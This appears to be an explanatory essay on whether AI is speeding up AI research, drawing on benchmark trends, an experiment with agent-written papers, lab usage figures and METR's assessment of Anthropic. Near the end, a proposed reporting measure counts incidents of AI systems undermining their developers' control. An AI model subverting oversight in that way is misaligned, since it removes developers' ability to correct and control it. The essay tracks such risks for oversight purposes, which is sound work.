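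Cunningham and colleagues describe one way round this. A system that was only trying to raise its benchmark scores might discover a method that lets AI learn from very few examples while it works, which could let it pick up other jobs quickly. Reed doubts that researchers in a data centre could recognise the best such method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. That seems too strong to me, because they could test whether a system learns unfamiliar games, programming languages and branches of mathematics. Success at all of these would be some evidence, though not proof, that it could learn other things.

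A commenter on Reed's essay also objected that AI might need less practice than Reed thinks, because neural networks sometimes go abruptly from memorising examples to learning the general rule, and nobody knows where that threshold lies. The commenter added that companies could start with industries where AI is easy to introduce, such as online software, and collect useful data cheaply. The commenter expected this partial deployment to make AI more general.

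The second objection weakens Reed's picture of an isolated data centre, because the leading laboratories already have many customers. But it also partly supports his point, since the data would still come from real work. The remaining dispute is over how much practice AI needs. If it needs years in each profession, automated research will change most of the economy slowly. If it learns a job as quickly as a capable new employee, a short period of practice might be enough, especially since a company can copy what one system has learned to all the others.

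Reed's argument is also less reassuring about safety than about the pace of economic change. Narrow capabilities include many skills that AI can practise on computers and score automatically, such as breaking into computer systems.

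## What the measurements show now that laboratories are trying

If AI was poor at AI research mainly because nobody had trained it to do research, it should have improved faster once laboratories started training it. According to Paleka, they had started by 2025. Since then, AI's scores on research tasks have risen steeply, and researchers have handed it far more of their work. Anthropic's models also seem to be improving about twice as fast as before. It is much harder to tell how much of this happened because developers were trying to make AI better at AI research.

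### Scores on research tasks

Anthropic has almost a year of comparable scores on its training-code task. The score rose from 2.9 in May 2025 to 52 in April 2026. In between, Clark lists 16.5 for Claude Opus 4.5 in November and 30 for Opus 4.6 in February. The score therefore doubled roughly every two and a half to three and a half months, and the doubling didn't speed up towards the end.

The score measures how fast the finished program runs, which is only loosely related to the skill needed to write it, because one good idea can double a program's speed. Anthropic doesn't say what score a person could reach in a month of work. It also designed the test and ran it on its own models.

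Clark collects results from several other tests. In CORE-Bench, an AI system has to reproduce a paper's results using the paper's code, and in MLE-Bench it competes in 75 machine learning competitions.

| Test | Earlier best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench (hardest tasks) | 21.5% in September 2024 | 95.5% in December 2025 |
| MLE-Bench | 16.9% in October 2024 | 64.4% in February 2026 |

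PostTrainBench comes closer to what laboratories do. An agent receives one of four small language models that have only been pretrained, and trains it further to score as high as possible on one benchmark, such as competition maths. By April 2026, the best agents averaged 25–28%, compared with 51% for the finished versions released by the models' developers. The developers presumably had far more time and computing power, but they needed a model that was good at many things, while the agent had only one score to raise.

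All these tests are scored automatically, so developers can train AI on similar tasks, and one would expect that training to produce high scores. The tests therefore provide little evidence about research that can't be scored this way. Some developers have instead sent AI-written papers to conferences, but reviewers' verdicts are unreliable. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the ones that are accepted.

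### Two rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, avoided these problems. They gave an AI agent the central question of a research paper that was not yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the answer. They then asked the paper's authors, who had spent months on the same question, to grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission.

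They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that analyses tables starts receiving a different kind of data. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to work on each paper's question, with $3,000 for running Claude and additional computing for experiments.

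The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

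The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas much like the authors' own, but abandoned them after weak tests on small datasets, some of them hand-picked or artificial. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Neither agent spent half its money. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and noticed many of the faults the human judges later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

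If an AI reviewer can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use reviews like these as a training score to target research judgement. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but can't confirm it, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

The sample is very small, and the judges knew that AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the team's core members have publicly argued that recursive self-improvement is unlikely to come soon, which the team disclosed as another possible bias (Buntz, 2026, *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*). But the AI reviewers disliked the papers too, and a repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways. That agent made the opposite budgeting mistake,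 spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving about 100 hours unused.

The team couldn't fully test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic limits how much the model helps with frontier AI research. Both companies have since released stronger models. It is also unclear how much a laboratory's progress depends on open-ended questions like these. If most progress comes from raising well-defined scores, agents that fail at open-ended research could still speed it up a great deal.

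### What agents do inside the laboratories

Until June 2026, AI agents at OpenAI ran for fewer total hours than the research staff worked. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000.

Hours are a poor measure of work done. If an agent did as much in an hour as a researcher, OpenAI's research labour would have grown to 4.1 times what its staff provide alone. If an agent did a tenth as much, it would have grown to only 1.31 times. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much an agent does in an hour compared with a researcher.

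Its figures on success are more informative. OpenAI had an AI system judge whether agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours needed at least one human intervention. The rates leave out tasks whose outcome was unclear. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, so some of the improvement may come from people learning what agents are good at.

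OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by the six phases of AI research. Use of agents grew in every phase between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the agents' output. Since a short plan can matter a lot, this share could understate agents' influence on planning.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes an index of how independently the company's AI works, based on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic worked out the levels from Slack messages and other internal documents. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. The share of Anthropic's AI research at that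 level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, where AI does at least large parts of a task under close direction. No area of the work reached level 5, full autonomy.

A count of tasks above a threshold can exaggerate a change. If a quarter of the tasks were just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement could have raised all of them to level 4 by August. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to assess AI's own work carries risk.

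### Why much more activity may bring little extra speed

While agents took on this work, the best public models seemed to improve at a fairly steady rate. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, which was long before agents worked more hours than people.

The two trends are compatible. Suppose people spend no time on the 26% of research that Claude leads, do another 64% twice as fast, and take as long as before on the remaining 10%. By Amdahl's law, research is then about 2.4 times as fast as it would be without AI. If progress in algorithms follows the square-root rule and accounts for half of AI progress, as in the earlier example, overall AI progress is only about 1.3 times as fast. An increase of that size would be hard to spot in a few months of benchmark scores.

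Work that agents speed up still has to pass through slower steps, such as human code review at Anthropic. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

Research also takes time to reach released models. Agents at OpenAI did not overtake people in hours worked until June 2026, and much of the design of a model released that September came from earlier work. Public scores from that autumn could therefore look steady even if research inside the company had already become much faster.

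### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published much stronger evidence that the pace had changed. Its researchers had spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. The data included results from unreleased models.

METR found that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes this finding. METR concluded more broadly that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

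Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but called the estimate very uncertain. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. Without that contribution the pace would have been about 1.2, so AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.6. This figure probably understates AI's effect, since Anthropic's engineers were already using Claude Code for part of the earlier period.

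The unreleased models matter to the result because, as Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate. A hypothetical company that normally gains 14 points a year and once gains an extra 10 has gained 24 that year, 1.7 times its usual amount, even if it then returns to its old rate. Later models that keep moving further from the old trend are harder to explain as a single jump. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

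The most dramatic numbers came from informal Slack polls, in which staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought and because faster individuals don't make the whole company equally fast.

Readers can't check much of the stronger evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing exactly what was causing the speed-up would show others how to go faster, and that the information was commercially sensitive.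 He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models. According to Mowshowitz, its team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration. METR also disagreed with its host, Anthropic, concluding that the company's public risk report in August had understated how much progress was speeding up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

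METR listed several ways its estimate could be wrong. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in general ability. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. On the other hand, the pace could rise further as AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and wasn't confident.

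A doubled pace also doesn't prove that the acceleration sustains itself, because Anthropic has been adding people and chips.

### AI's contribution and the effect of trying

Even if METR's 80% estimate of what AI contributed to research were exactly right, it wouldn't show why AI was able to contribute. The figure would be the same whether Claude became useful to Anthropic's researchers through targeted training or as a by-product of other work.

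Other inputs could also explain an acceleration in progress, but only if they began to grow faster, because an input that grows at a constant rate can account only for steady progress. METR was confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster. But experimental compute and the number of researchers are separate inputs, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much computing laboratories use to run AI for research.

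The laboratories' own figures have the same gap. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. It conceded that this almost certainly overstated the real gain, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control*. Tom's Hardware adds that Anthropic didn't separate AI's contribution to its models' recent progress from the contributions of more computing, more data and human research.

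### Comparing targeted and untargeted tasks

A better test would track AI performance over the same period on two groups of tasks, one that laboratories train on because it is part of AI research and one that nobody trains on. General improvement in AI should help both groups. If lack of effort was the main obstacle, performance on the first group should improve faster once the training begins.

In the invented example below, the numbers show how many times a year the length of task that AI can complete doubles.

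| | Before targeted training | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks | 1.5 | 4 | +2.5 |
| Tasks nobody trains on | 1.5 | 2.5 | +1 |

Progress on research tasks sped up by 2.5 doublings a year. Untargeted tasks sped up by 1 doubling a year, so that much of the gain would probably have come anyway, and the remaining 1.5 is the estimated effect of laboratories trying. Time horizons measured separately for each field would suit this comparison because they express different skills in the same unit, the time a person would need to do the task.

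The difference in progress between targeted and untargeted tasks could understate the effect of targeting if training on research tasks also improves the untargeted ones. For example, a model that learned to speed up training code might then be able to speed up any program. The difference could also overstate the effect, because laboratories tend to target skills that they expect to improve quickly.

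Anthropic has published figures that come close to this comparison. Between Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview in April 2026, the score on the training-code task rose from 16.5 to 52, while the score on the company's test of research judgement rose from 51% to 64%. Fast code is easier to target than judgement, so this is roughly the pattern we would expect if the argument from lack of effort were right. But a tripling in speed and a gain of 13 percentage points have no common unit, and Anthropic doesn't disclose which of the two skills it trained on.

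In the project behind the rejected papers, the same model, with the same computing, handled the engineering but failed at the judgement, so a shortage of computing can't easily explain the difference. Lack of training might explain it, as might the difficulty of judgement itself or the difficulty of scoring it.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need tasks of four kinds.

| | Developers train on it | Nobody trains on it |
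|---|---|---|
| **Easy to score** | Speeding up training code | Playing a newly invented game |
| **Hard to score** | Writing a business report | Judging which of two obscure historical theories is better |

If AI improved quickly on everything in the left column, effort would seem to matter most. If it improved quickly on everything in the top row, including tasks nobody was training it for, ease of scoring would matter more. In that case, trying harder to teach research judgement might achieve little until someone found a good way to score it.

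A laboratory could answer the question more directly by training two copies of a model with the same amount of computing, one on AI research tasks and the other on equally difficult tasks from other fields, and then testing both on research problems that neither was trained on. This would be expensive at full scale, and a company that found a large effect would have good commercial reasons to keep it secret.

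### What companies could report

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed measures for tracking the automation of AI research and its consequences. They include the following.

| Measure | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Tests on AI research tasks | Whether AI could do the work, and whether safety research is keeping up |
| Randomised trials comparing people and AI | How the two perform under controlled conditions |
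| Staff surveys | How much more productive researchers feel |
| Researchers' use of time | Which work people still do themselves |
| Number of researchers | Whether companies need fewer people |
| Distribution of computing | What the chips are used for |
| Capital share of research spending | Whether money is moving from salaries to computing |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | How much control people have handed over |
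| Lists of AI permissions | What AI systems are allowed to do |
| Reviews of past oversight | How many errors got past the checks |
| AI subversion incidents | How often AI systems undermine their developers' control |

They consider the measures most useful together. If AI made more of the important decisions and more of its errors got past reviewers, that would be more worrying than either change alone. They suggest that companies could report sensitive figures to governments confidentially, perhaps for publication as industry totals.

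Companies have started to publish some measurements. Anthropic disclosed that safety work took about 6% of the computing it used for AI research in one week of July, and about 12% of the computing used for research carried out by AI. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the company called these figures conservative, because it counted work as capabilities work when it helped safety and capabilities equally.

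Cunningham and colleagues similarly want to know how much computing went into training each model since 2024, how research budgets are split between people and different uses of computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

Data like these would make it easier to estimate how much AI speeds up research. To find out how much it matters that developers are trying to make AI better at AI research, outsiders would also need to know what share of a model's training consists of AI research tasks, and when the developer started including them. Neither fact would reveal the tasks, so a company might be able to share both with an evaluator such as METR without helping its rivals much.
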